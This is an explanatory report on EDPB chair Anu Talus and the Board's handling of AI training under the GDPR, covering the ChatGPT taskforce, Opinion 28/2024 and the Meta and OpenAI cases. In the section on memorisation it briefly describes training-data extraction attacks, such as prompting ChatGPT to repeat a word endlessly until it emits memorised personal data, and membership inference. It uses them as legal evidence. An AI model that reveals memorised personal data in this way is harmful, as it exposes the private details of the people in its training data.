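# Anu Talus and the European Data Protection Board on AI models

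## Anu Talus, the Board and the first response to ChatGPT, 2023 to July 2024

Anu Talus is a Finnish lawyer who heads Finland's data protection authority and has chaired the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board) since May 2023. The Board brings together the national authorities that supervise the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who supervises the EU's own institutions, is also a member. When Talus became chair, ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, had been public for about six months. Developers train the language models behind such chatbots on enormous amounts of text. They copy much of it from web pages, and a good deal of that text is about people. The Board has been considering since then whether the GDPR allows this, and on what conditions.

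According to the EDPB's *Biography Anu Talus, Chair European Data Protection Board*, Talus holds a doctorate in law from the University of Helsinki and spent over ten years as a senior adviser at the Finnish Ministry of Justice. There she represented Finland in the GDPR negotiations and led the regulation's national implementation. She was also seconded to the European Commission's unit for international data flows. Her dissertation examined how to reconcile public access to documents with the protection of the people named in them, a conflict that AI training has since revived in another form.

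Talus was deputy ombudsman from August 2019, according to the EDPS's *Anu Talus* page. She became Data Protection Ombudsman, the head of the office, at the start of November 2020, when she gave an interview for Global Data Review's *Q+A* (2020). The title appears as "Information Commissioner" on the Board's English pages. She still held the post on 21 October 2025, when she presented slides on the office's work to a committee of the Finnish parliament (Talus, 2025, *Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimiston kuuleminen hallintovaliokunnassa*).

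The Board's members elected Talus chair on 25 May 2023 to succeed Andrea Jelinek, with 19 of 27 votes after two rounds. The term is five years, renewable once, so her first runs to May 2028. In the EDPB's announcement, *Anu Talus elected new Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2023), she pointed out that some of the EU's new digital laws overlapped with the GDPR and asked for a coherent framework. "Grey areas are in no one's favour," she said, meaning both the people whose data the authorities protect and the businesses that need legal certainty.

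### What the Board and its chair can do

Most of what the Board produces is advice. Its guidelines explain how the authorities interpret the GDPR, and companies and courts can consult them, but they are not legally binding. Opinions under Article 64 are narrower. Some concern a national authority's draft decision. In others, under Article 64(2), the Board answers a general question from an authority, the Commission or the chair. In May 2024, for example, it answered a question from the French authority about facial recognition at airports. According to the EDPB's summary, *Facial recognition at airports*, the Board accepted only systems in which passengers hold either their own biometric data or the sole key to it.

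If an authority departs from an Article 64 opinion, the matter can return to the Board under Article 65, where the Board's decision is binding. Article 65 also covers a more common dispute, in which national authorities disagree about a draft decision against a company that operates across borders.

Even then, the Board cannot itself investigate a company, inspect its premises or fine it; only the national supervisory authorities can. In April 2023 the Board settled a dispute over Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States by instructing Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to impose a fine. The DPC then wrote the final decision and fined Meta €1.2 billion.

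The chair's powers are mostly procedural. Talus convenes the meetings and prepares their agenda, sees that the Board performs its tasks on time, directs the secretariat and represents the Board in public. She can ask the Board for an opinion under Article 64(2), and her vote breaks a tie in the final round of voting on a binding dispute decision. Otherwise she has one vote, as the head of the Finnish authority. Experts from the national authorities draft the texts, the members amend them and a majority adopts them, whether or not the chair is present.

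Her quotations in press releases therefore can't all be read as personal views. When Talus urged airlines to find "less intrusive ways to streamline passenger flows", she was presenting a position that the Board's members had just adopted, whereas her remark about grey areas on the day of her election was her own.

### Why training on web text raises a GDPR question

Suppose an amateur football club posts on its website that its goalkeeper, whom it names, will miss the season after knee surgery. The sentence is personal data because it relates to an identifiable living person (the data subject). The club decided why and how to publish it, so the club is the controller and needs a legal basis under one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as the goalkeeper's consent. The mention of surgery is also health information, a special category of data that Article 9 forbids processing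 unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

A company then uses web scraping, or automated copying, to collect the page and billions of others for training a language model. Because the company has its own purpose, it also becomes a controller, and it cannot rely on the club's legal basis. The goalkeeper has probably never heard of the company. During training, software converts the text into fragments and uses them to adjust the model's numerical parameters. It is then hard to say whether the model still contains the sentence in any sense. Yet a user who types in the goalkeeper's name may be told about the knee surgery, or about a different operation that never took place.

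Developers could not ask everyone named on the web for consent, so they have relied on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. This legal basis requires that the developer's interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for it, and that it is not overridden by the interests or rights of the people whose data is used.

### Italy's order and the taskforce

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later the Garante's president used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order was provisional and took effect immediately. The full authority ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento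 dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

The breach prompted the Garante to act, but its objections went well beyond security. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the later decision in which the authority fined OpenAI, describes them. The Garante had objected to the use of personal data to train the algorithms behind the service. It had also found that some of ChatGPT's statements about people were false, which made the personal data inaccurate, and that OpenAI had no age check on a service meant for people over 13. The complaints about training and accuracy concern how language models work, so better security cannot resolve them.

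In its *ChatGPT* notice of April 2023, Garante Privacy offered to suspend the order if OpenAI adopted a set of measures by the end of the month. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, but the investigation continued. According to Chiara's (2025) academic report on the case, OpenAI told the Garante that its training data came from publicly available internet pages, licensed third-party sources, and users and human trainers. OpenAI also said that it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data, avoided the dark web and used software to remove personal information. It named legitimate interest as its legal basis for training.

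One national authority could do all this alone because the GDPR's one-stop shop did not apply to OpenAI. Under that system, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and the others work through it. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each authority could investigate ChatGPT on its own territory and could, in principle, reach a different conclusion about the same model. The Polish and Austrian authorities also opened cases.

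The Board responded by creating a taskforce in April 2023, a month before Talus's election. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* described the taskforce's job as coordination, exchange of information and a common approach. The taskforce had no authority to take over the cases. From 15 February 2024 OpenAI had an Irish company as its EU establishment, which made the DPC its lead authority for cross-border matters, but several other authorities kept the investigations they had opened before that date.

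### The taskforce report of 23 May 2024

The authorities adopted the taskforce's report at a Board meeting a year after Talus's election. It covers investigations between November 2022 and February 2024, and its findings are all preliminary. The EDPB described them as views on certain aspects that did not prejudge what each authority would decide in its own case. Hummel and Varghese of Reuters quoted the taskforce's phrase for them, a "common denominator" among national authorities, in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*.

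The taskforce first divided ChatGPT's use of personal data into five stages: collecting the training data, pre-processing it (which includes filtering), training the model, handling prompts and output, and training the model again on prompts. The stages matter because a controller needs a legal basis for each act of processing, and the people affected differ from stage to stage. The first three can involve data about people who have never opened ChatGPT, while someone who types in a question about their own illness is affected by the last two and has at least had the chance to read OpenAI's terms.

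OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for the scraping stages. The Italian authority had already told the company that it could not simply rely on its contract with users, according to *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, an article from the compliance news service GRIP. The taskforce neither accepted legitimate interest nor ruled it out. It said that safeguards play a "special role" in the balancing test, because they reduce the effect on the people concerned and so can tip the test in the company's favour. For example, a developer could define precise criteria for what it collects, and leave out certain categories of data and certain sources, such as public social media profiles. *The Data Brief*, from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, quotes the taskforce as adding that developers should delete or anonymise scraped personal data "before the training stage". OpenAI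 would have to prove that its measures worked.

The hardest passage concerns special category data. One exception in Article 9 covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public", but the taskforce said that being on an open web page is not enough to qualify. As the Irish law firm Philip Lee explained, the controller has to ascertain whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. In the football example, the club published the news of the surgery, and the goalkeeper may not have known. The taskforce conceded that nobody could examine scraped data case by case at this scale. It again pointed to safeguards, and automated filtering of sensitive data is an obvious candidate.

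Lawyers drew opposite conclusions from this. Philip Lee found the report "perhaps more accepting than many were expecting". Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm of the law firm Morrison Foerster read it as a ban on training with sensitive data from public websites. MoFo (2024) summarises their view that such a ban would rule out functional language models and is untenable under the case law of the EU Court of Justice.

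Both readings have some support, because the taskforce set a test for each piece of data while admitting that no developer could apply it to each piece. The Court faced a similar problem in *GC and Others* (2019). It held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means after someone asks for the removal of a link. If model developers are in the same position, Moerel and Storm have a strong case. But a search engine links to pages that others keep online, whereas a developer uses the text to build its own product and can filter it first. That difference favours the taskforce, at least where good filters exist.

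The taskforce was firmer on fairness, holding that a controller may not shift the risks of its business onto the people whose data it uses. A company that offers a chatbot to the public should assume that people will eventually type in personal data, their own or somebody else's, and it cannot answer a complaint by citing a clause that forbade this. OpenAI had taken some steps to address the issue, but the taskforce had not yet examined them.

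The duty to inform people also depends on the stage of processing. OpenAI collects prompts directly from users, so it must tell them clearly that it may train on what they write, and be able to prove that it did. Offering an opt-out does not remove that duty. The rule is looser for scraped data, because a controller that obtains data indirectly need not notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI might be able to use this exemption if it met the conditions, so people whose data was scraped will probably never be notified individually.

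The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a language model generates text from probabilities, and the taskforce noted that OpenAI's training method could lead to biased or invented output. It accepted that the purpose of processing data in training was not to supply accurate facts, but thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's output about a person as true. OpenAI therefore had to explain how ChatGPT generates its output and warn explicitly that it may be biased or made up. The taskforce wrote that these warnings help but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". It did not set out what would be sufficient. A developer could read this as requiring better models, filters on questions about private individuals, or something that no language model of the time could deliver.

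The same difficulty came up with individual rights. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a controller to give them access to their data, correct errors in it or erase it. OpenAI encouraged people to ask for erasure where correction was not technically feasible. The taskforce insisted that people must be able to exercise their rights easily and wanted OpenAI to keep improving its methods, but it did not say whether erasure is an acceptable substitute for correction. For the goalkeeper, correction would leave a true statement about the knee, while erasure would leave a chatbot that declines to discuss the goalkeeper at all.

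GRIP complained that key legal issues remained unresolved a year after the taskforce had begun, and that national authorities had reportedly been waiting for its recommendations. The complaint is fair, but the taskforce had little choice, because a ruling on lawfulness would have prejudged open national cases that it had no power to decide. William Fry noted that the report was not formal guidance and covered data subjects' rights only superficially, but thought developers could use the questionnaire in the annex as a checklist. The questionnaire, several pages of detailed questions for OpenAI, at least showed what an investigator would ask. In the summer of 2024, a developer could tell from all this which safeguards the authorities wanted, but not whether scraping would be lawful once every one of them was in place.

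Companies were already relying on legitimate interest before the question was answered. Philip Lee noted that Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI also cited it. At the meeting where it adopted the report, the Board decided to write guidelines on generative AI, starting with scraping.

### The July 2024 statement on the AI Act

In May 2024, the Board also asked its technology experts for a statement on who should enforce the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems largely by the risk they pose and applies alongside the GDPR. Each member state had to appoint market surveillance authorities, which check whether systems on the market comply, by 2 August 2025. Each state could choose which authorities to appoint, as the CNIL, the French data protection authority, explained in *AI Act* (2024).

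The Board adopted its statement on 16 July 2024, four days after the AI Act's publication. The Act already pointed to data protection authorities for high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, the administration of justice and democratic processes, and the Board wanted governments to appoint them. It asked governments to consider the same authorities for other high-risk systems, particularly in sectors where the use of personal data is likely to affect people's rights. The Board wanted any data protection authority that was appointed to be the single point of contact for the public and other regulators. It also asked for clear procedures between all the bodies involved, including the Commission's AI Office.

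The EDPB reasoned that data protection authorities had already dealt with AI's effects on fundamental rights, and that having one body apply both laws would reduce the risk of conflicting decisions. In its announcement, Deputy Chair Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou also cited the authorities' full independence and argued that "most AI systems involve processing of personal data".

That last point is true but does not settle much. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and a data protection authority has no special skill in judging whether a surgical robot or a lift controller fails safely. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the Act relies by default on those products' existing regulators, and for much of the AI that banks use, it relies on financial supervisors. Staffing was also a concern, since most data protection authorities already had more complaints than they could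 handle quickly.

The members also disagreed among themselves. Talus was absent and Nicolaidou presided. According to the EDPB's minutes, *95th Plenary meeting* (2024), one member proposed changes to give states more flexibility over the authorities' role, and some others agreed. Opponents replied that the existing text already allowed governments to consult their authorities and decide otherwise. There was also concern that the changes could weaken the authorities' position with their own governments. The members made one change and adopted the statement with one objection and one abstention.

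Governments took the advice only in part. Finland divided supervision among several existing authorities under legislation in force since January 2026. Talus's office is one of them, but the single point of contact is Traficom, the transport and communications agency. Talus had already listed new tasks under EU digital and data rules among the office's duties in the October 2025 presentation. Italy's data protection authority had been the first to act against ChatGPT, but a law of September 2025 gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency.

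## The December 2024 opinion on AI models

By the summer of 2024, Europe's data protection authorities disagreed about whether a finished language model contains personal data. Denmark's authority had written in 2023 that it does not, and Hamburg's took the same view in July 2024. On 4 September the DPC, which is the lead regulator for many of the companies concerned, asked the Board for an opinion under Article 64(2). According to McCann FitzGerald's *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion*, the DPC had never used this power before.

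The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024) mentions complaints about AI training from Ireland and, by referral, from other countries. It contains four questions:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the legal definition of personal data, and how can a developer demonstrate that a given model does?
2. How can a developer show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal basis for training?
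3. How can a company show the same for using the model afterwards?
4. If the training was unlawful, what follows for the model's later use?

Talus's role was procedural. On 13 September she and the DPC accepted the file as complete, which gave the Board eight weeks to adopt an opinion. She then extended the deadline because the matter was complex. The GDPR allows the chair to add up to six weeks for this reason. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December, in the last week available, and Talus signed it.

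When the EDPB published the opinion the next day, it quoted Talus as saying that AI may bring many opportunities and that innovation should happen "ethically, safely, and in a way that benefits everyone". She added that the Board wanted to support responsible innovation by ensuring that personal data are protected. Her statement, made on the Board's behalf, did not go beyond the text its members had adopted.

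The Board had held one event for stakeholders and consulted the Commission's AI Office. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, complained in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025) that the timetable was rushed and that outsiders had limited, uneven access. The GDPR sets the timetable, so that at least was not the Board's choice.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so anyone can store, copy or sell an anonymous model without needing a legal basis under the regulation. The developer is still responsible for any use of personal data to train it.

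The Board answered the first question by saying that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The wording is clumsy, but it means that some models are anonymous and others are not, so an authority has to examine each one.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If training has made "knee surgery" the most likely continuation of a sentence about the injured goalkeeper, the right prompt will produce that information, even though the model has no entry under the goalkeeper's name. The Board described such data as "absorbed" in the parameters. In its view, information stored in mathematical form can still relate to a person, and even a wrong statement that the model infers about someone can be personal data.

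Some models fail from the start, such as one that a developer has tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. For models not designed to provide training subjects' data, the Board set two conditions in paragraph 43, and a model must meet both:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

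The first condition concerns people who have the model file and can analyse its parameters, while the second concerns anyone who can type in a question. Both must hold "for any data subject", taking into account all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

Those last words make the test much harder to pass, because the model has to be safe for each person rather than on average. Suppose a developer trains a model on text about 100 million people, and the model exposes one in a million of them. The average risk looks negligible, but 100 people are exposed. The risk is also probably uneven, because models tend to memorise passages that recur often in the training data. The 100 may be people whose details dozens of websites have copied, and a well-aimed query might extract those details nearly every time.

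The developer has to supply the evidence, and paragraphs 44 to 58 of the opinion list what authorities should look for. The list starts with design: which sources the developer chose or excluded, how it filtered the data, and whether it used privacy-preserving training methods. The Board's example of such a method is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. Its standard form ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given result by at most a fixed factor. This limit suits a test about individuals better than an average does, although someone who appears in thousands of records gets weaker protection.

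Authorities should then look at audits and tests against known attacks. One such attack, membership inference, is meant to reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Good results prove only that the model resists the attacks tested. Filters on a chatbot's output can help with the second condition but do nothing against someone who has the model file. Authorities may also accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can access than for one that anybody can download.

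Finally, the developer must document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle, even if no one has extracted personal data from the model.

Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that this causes problems for any model that returns information about public figures. Almost every general chatbot can name a country's finance minister, and the Board made no exception for public figures. On a strict reading, then, hardly any general chatbot runs on an anonymous model.

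### Memorisation and the Hamburg thesis

The Board relied on research in which computer scientists had recovered training data from models. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to generate large amounts of text and found passages in it copied verbatim from the training data, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Nasr and colleagues did the same with newer models, including ChatGPT, in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like an assistant, which hid the memorised text without removing it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, it produced some of that text.

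Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In July 2025, the German federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a reply to that authority's consultation, the law professor Pesch (2025) wrote that researchers had extracted training data, including personal data, from every relevant pretrained language model. Pesch cited two studies from 2025 among others. Nobody could yet extract the data efficiently and systematically, so the total amount in any model was unknown. Pesch also warned that removing one person's data from a model can make the remaining data easier to extract.

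Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. Its first argument concerns tokens, the fragments that software cuts text into before training. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which relates to a person. The model holds only numbers that reflect, for instance, how often "ller" follows "Mü" in a given context. The EU Court of Justice, by contrast, had applied the term personal data to information such as IP addresses and exam answers, each of which points to a particular person.

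Its second argument concerned the effort needed to identify someone. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money or labour. Extraction attacks require expertise, and confirming a result requires access to the original training data. Some attacks may also break German law. The Nasr team had put the cost of its queries at about $200, but HmbBfDI objected that this left out the researchers' time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. If a model contains no personal data, people can demand access, correction or erasure only for what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, and a company could use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

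The argument from tokens would apply equally to a text file on a disk, which is also a string of numbers, none of them about Mia Müller, but can clearly contain personal data. Hamburg was right that no key restores the whole training set, but the GDPR protects even a single sentence about a person, and researchers have recovered many such sentences. The argument about illegal attacks is stronger, and Jameson and colleagues also asked how an attack could count as a lawful means. But it does not cover cases where ordinary users get personal data without attacking anything. Pesch noted that a simple prompt beginning "Who is" can be enough.

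Pesch also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Hamburg authority expressly gave up its thesis at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. Since then the dispute has been more about facts than principle. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that anonymity depends on the model's architecture, the likelihood of re-identification and the means realistically available. The Board would hardly object. Pesch accepted that a model with extractable data can be anonymous if identification is not reasonably likely, but thought that public, general-purpose models fail this test.

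### Legitimate interest, step by step

A developer whose model is not anonymous needs a legal basis for both training and using it. The Board confirmed that legitimate interest can be the basis for both if the developer passes all three steps of the test.

In another invented case, a company scrapes a motorcycle repair forum, along with many other sites, to train a chatbot. One member, who posts under her own name, mentions in a thread about selling her bike that she is behind on her mortgage.

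The company should pass the first step easily. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and the Board gave developing "a conversational agent to assist users" as an example of such an interest. A company that collected the posts in case they proved useful one day would fail this step.

Necessity is harder to show. The processing must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. If a model built without personal data would do as well, the company may not use personal data. A chatbot can learn from the forum how people explain a faulty carburettor without learning members' names, so a company that did not replace the names with fake ones should have a good reason. The company must also justify the volume of personal data it collected. The Board set no numerical limit, and an outsider will find it difficult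 to prove that a developer could have managed with half the text.

The third step weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. The Board singled out financial data as a type whose use can seriously affect people, and it warned that indiscriminate scraping may make people feel watched and censor themselves. Benefits also count, including any to those whose data is used.

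Much depends on what the member could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether the post was public, what kind of site it was on, what privacy settings the site offered, whether she has any relationship with the company, and whether she knows the data is online. She posted in public, which favours the company. But she was writing for other motorcyclists, perhaps years before chatbots were common, and has never dealt with the company. A paragraph about AI training in the company's privacy policy does not by itself mean she could reasonably expect it.

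If the balance goes against the company, it can still add mitigating measures. The Board suggested, among others:

- leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights;
- letting people opt out without giving reasons, whereas the GDPR's right to object requires grounds relating to the person's own situation;
- erasing data on request even where the law does not require it;
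- excluding sensitive sites, and sites that use a robots.txt file to refuse scraping;
- letting people report that the model has reproduced their data.

Such measures count only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Replacing names with fake ones may be an extra safeguard in one case and a legal duty in another, where it doesn't count, so the list is hard for companies to plan with. An opt-out is of little use to the motorcyclist unless she finds out about the scraping in time, which is presumably why the Board also suggested media campaigns and emails.

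Jameson and colleagues saw one concession to developers. The ChatGPT taskforce had named public social media profiles as a source to exclude, but the Board no longer implied that such data was off limits.

### Models trained unlawfully

When a developer has trained a model without a valid legal basis for processing the data, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. The Board did not examine other breaches, such as a failure to inform people.

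The Board set out three scenarios for later use of the model, with consequences that depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

In the first scenario, the developer itself later uses a model that retains personal data. The authority must decide case by case whether training and use are separate activities and how far the original breach affects the use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the use, the breach counts in the balancing test. An order to delete the data would also prevent its further use.

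In the second case, another company uses the model. If a bank licenses the forum chatbot, it is responsible for its own processing and should have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check must be. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a declaration that the system complies with data protection law, but the Board said this may not be conclusive. Developers often disclose little about their training data, so even a careful bank may learn only what is already public.

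The third scenario is the most favorable to developers. If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The GDPR does apply to new personal data that users type in, but the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of handling that data.

An obvious objection is that the developer keeps the benefit of unlawful training. It can build a valuable model from data it had no right to use, remove the traces of personal data and sell the result, while a competitor that obeyed the law has a weaker model. The Board's partial answer is that authorities can still act against the original training, including by ordering the model's deletion. That protects people only if an authority acts, and deletion may be hard to justify as proportionate once the model no longer threatens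 anyone's privacy. A large fine would be a more natural way to take away the profit.

The loophole is limited in practice because few general chatbots are likely to pass the strict anonymity test. In *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi told Armangau that the distinction was plausible in theory but unrealistic to apply at the threshold the Board had set. Armangau also writes that companies may not deploy models built on illegally processed data, but the Board did not go that far in any of the three scenarios.

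### What the Board left out

The Board listed five subjects it did not analyse: special category data, automated decisions about people, the reuse of data for a new purpose, impact assessments, and data protection by design. The omission of special category data is the most serious gap, because legitimate interest does not lift the Article 9 ban on processing it.

The Board did recall a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice ruled on data collected in bulk. If the controller cannot separate the items when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies. In the motorcycle example, one member's post about depression could be enough. Any large scrape of the web will contain such posts, so a developer could follow all the advice on legitimate interest and still break the law.

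Jameson and colleagues also noted that the Board did not discuss judgments in which the Court had recognised that search engines can rely on legitimate interest. The Board did not say whether model developers deserve the same treatment.

### Reactions to "case by case"

Industry welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest, the part of the opinion it had wanted most. Claudia Canelles Quaroni of CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, said it meant that developers could properly train models on personal data. IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training DPA discretion* also quotes her call for "greater legal clarity and a practical framework". In the same article, Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells called the Board's approach pragmatic and its detailed account of the balancing test very revealing.

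EDRi objected to the same confirmation because it lets companies train on people's data without asking them. The network compared the opinion to a Rorschach test, in which everyone sees what they want to see. Domínguez de Olazábal also warned that the discretion left to national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement, as had already happened under the GDPR.

Other lawyers focused more on whether clients could use the opinion. Jameson and colleagues counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate. They expected authorities to diverge and considered the French authority's guidance on legitimate interest more comprehensive. Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024) describes a high bar with little detail on how to apply the recommendations, and Slaughter and May, in *AI development meets GDPR*, was unsure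 whether developers could feasibly carry them out. The legal scholar Barczentewicz was the harshest critic. In *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, he found the opinion of "very limited usefulness" and argued that a developer could work through the whole list of measures with no guarantee of satisfying every authority. He blamed the way the GDPR organises enforcement more than the opinion's drafting.

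The Board explained that the DPC's questions covered every kind of model trained on personal data, from a small fraud detector to a general chatbot, and that the technology was changing quickly. National authorities are also responsible for investigating particular models, and the Board addressed the opinion to them rather than to developers.

These reasons justify case-by-case findings on whether a given model leaks data. They are less convincing for questions of law, such as whether public figures count in the anonymity test or whether developers can rely on the search engine judgments, because the answers would be the same for every chatbot. Developers could tell from the opinion what evidence to prepare, but not how much would be enough.

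The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) nevertheless said it had got what it needed. Its chairperson, Des Hogan, spoke of "much needed clarity". Commissioner Dale Sunderland said the opinion would help the commission in its talks with companies before they launched new models in the EU, and in handling the many complaints about AI it had already received.

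## Enforcement after the opinion, 2025 and 2026

The opinion's first large test was Meta's plan to train language models on Facebook and Instagram posts, a plan that had also helped prompt the opinion. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC, its lead authority, that it wanted to use public content from adult users across the EU. The DPC raised concerns. On 6 June the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced complaints in 11 member states, according to a timeline from the German law blog CR-online. noyb wanted the authorities to use Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority take temporary measures on its own territory without waiting for the lead authority. Eight days later the DPC (2024) welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan.

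### Meta's return in 2025

Meta revised its plans after the opinion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). RTÉ listed clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period and information on how to make old posts private among the changes. Meta also removed direct identifiers from the data and filtered the model's output. It announced the new plan on 14 April 2025 and set 27 May as the start of training.

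The DPC let the launch go ahead but did not formally find the training lawful. It told Meta to evaluate its safeguards in a report due in October 2025, and said it would keep monitoring.

Neither the Board nor Talus appears to have taken a public position on the launch. The opinion names no company, and Talus's comments on it were just as general. The DPC issued no draft decision on Meta's training, so the other authorities had nothing to formally object to and no dispute could reach the Board.

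The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia took Meta to court instead. It sent a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The association argued that Meta had no valid legal basis and was also breaking the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. In mid-May noyb also wrote to Meta, threatening an injunction and a possible class action.

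The main objection was that Meta should ask for consent first. Meta can message each of its users, whereas a company that scrapes the web cannot contact everyone it finds there. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, called this a peculiar argument. He pointed out that people can withdraw their consent, but that withdrawal could not end the processing if a trained model still contains their data. This difficulty is real, but it also arises when someone objects after training, so it is a better argument for asking people early than for not asking them.

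### The Cologne ruling

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May 2025, four days before training began. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court cited the 2024 opinion as support for using this basis for AI training. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* adds that the judges stressed Meta's compliance with the opinion.

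On necessity, Meta persuaded the court that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data and that none worked as well. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, in the balancing test, the court gave weight to the removal of names and telephone numbers, the right to object before training started, and Meta's use of only public posts. Anyone could already read those posts, so the judges thought it less serious if a model later reproduced them.

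The court also held that users could expect AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta's new privacy policy took effect. This is the weakest of its reasons. Meta had announced its pause 12 days earlier, so a user who posted a photo that autumn could reasonably have thought Meta had dropped the plan. The Board had also written that a passage in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation. And the reasoning does not cover the years of posts from before June 2024, for which the court has to rely mainly on the right to object.

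The opinion did not cover sensitive data, so the court had to go beyond it. The court treated what users post publicly about their own health or politics as information they have made public themselves. For posts about other people, it followed the search engine case *GC and Others*, so the ban on processing sensitive data applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. This approach makes training workable, but a person whose illness is mentioned in a relative's post has to find out about the post before they can ask for removal.

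The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and consistent with both the DPC's assessment and the Board's opinion. Hamburg's data protection authority had disagreed, and shortly before the launch it opened an urgent procedure to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months, according to an earlier note by Taylor Wessing (2025). The authority dropped the plan after the ruling and said it preferred a common European approach.

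The Cologne ruling is final, as Loschelder (2025) explains, because German law allows no further appeal in interim proceedings of this kind. The court decided only whether to stop Meta immediately. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, for lack of urgency. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled after a full trial, and the EU Court of Justice has not ruled on whether Meta's training is lawful.

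### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI on 20 December 2024, at the end of the investigation that began with its 2023 order against ChatGPT. The Garante (2024) also ordered the company to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people how to object to the use of their data for training.

The press release noted that the decision came after the Board's opinion. But the decision is dated 2 November, more than six weeks before the Board adopted the opinion, so the Garante cannot have relied on it. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's appeal, lists five grounds for the fine:

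- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the data breach of March 2023.
- It could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began.
- Its privacy policy told people too little.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The Garante's second ground concerns only OpenAI's failure to choose a legal basis in time. It leaves open whether legitimate interest would have been good enough.

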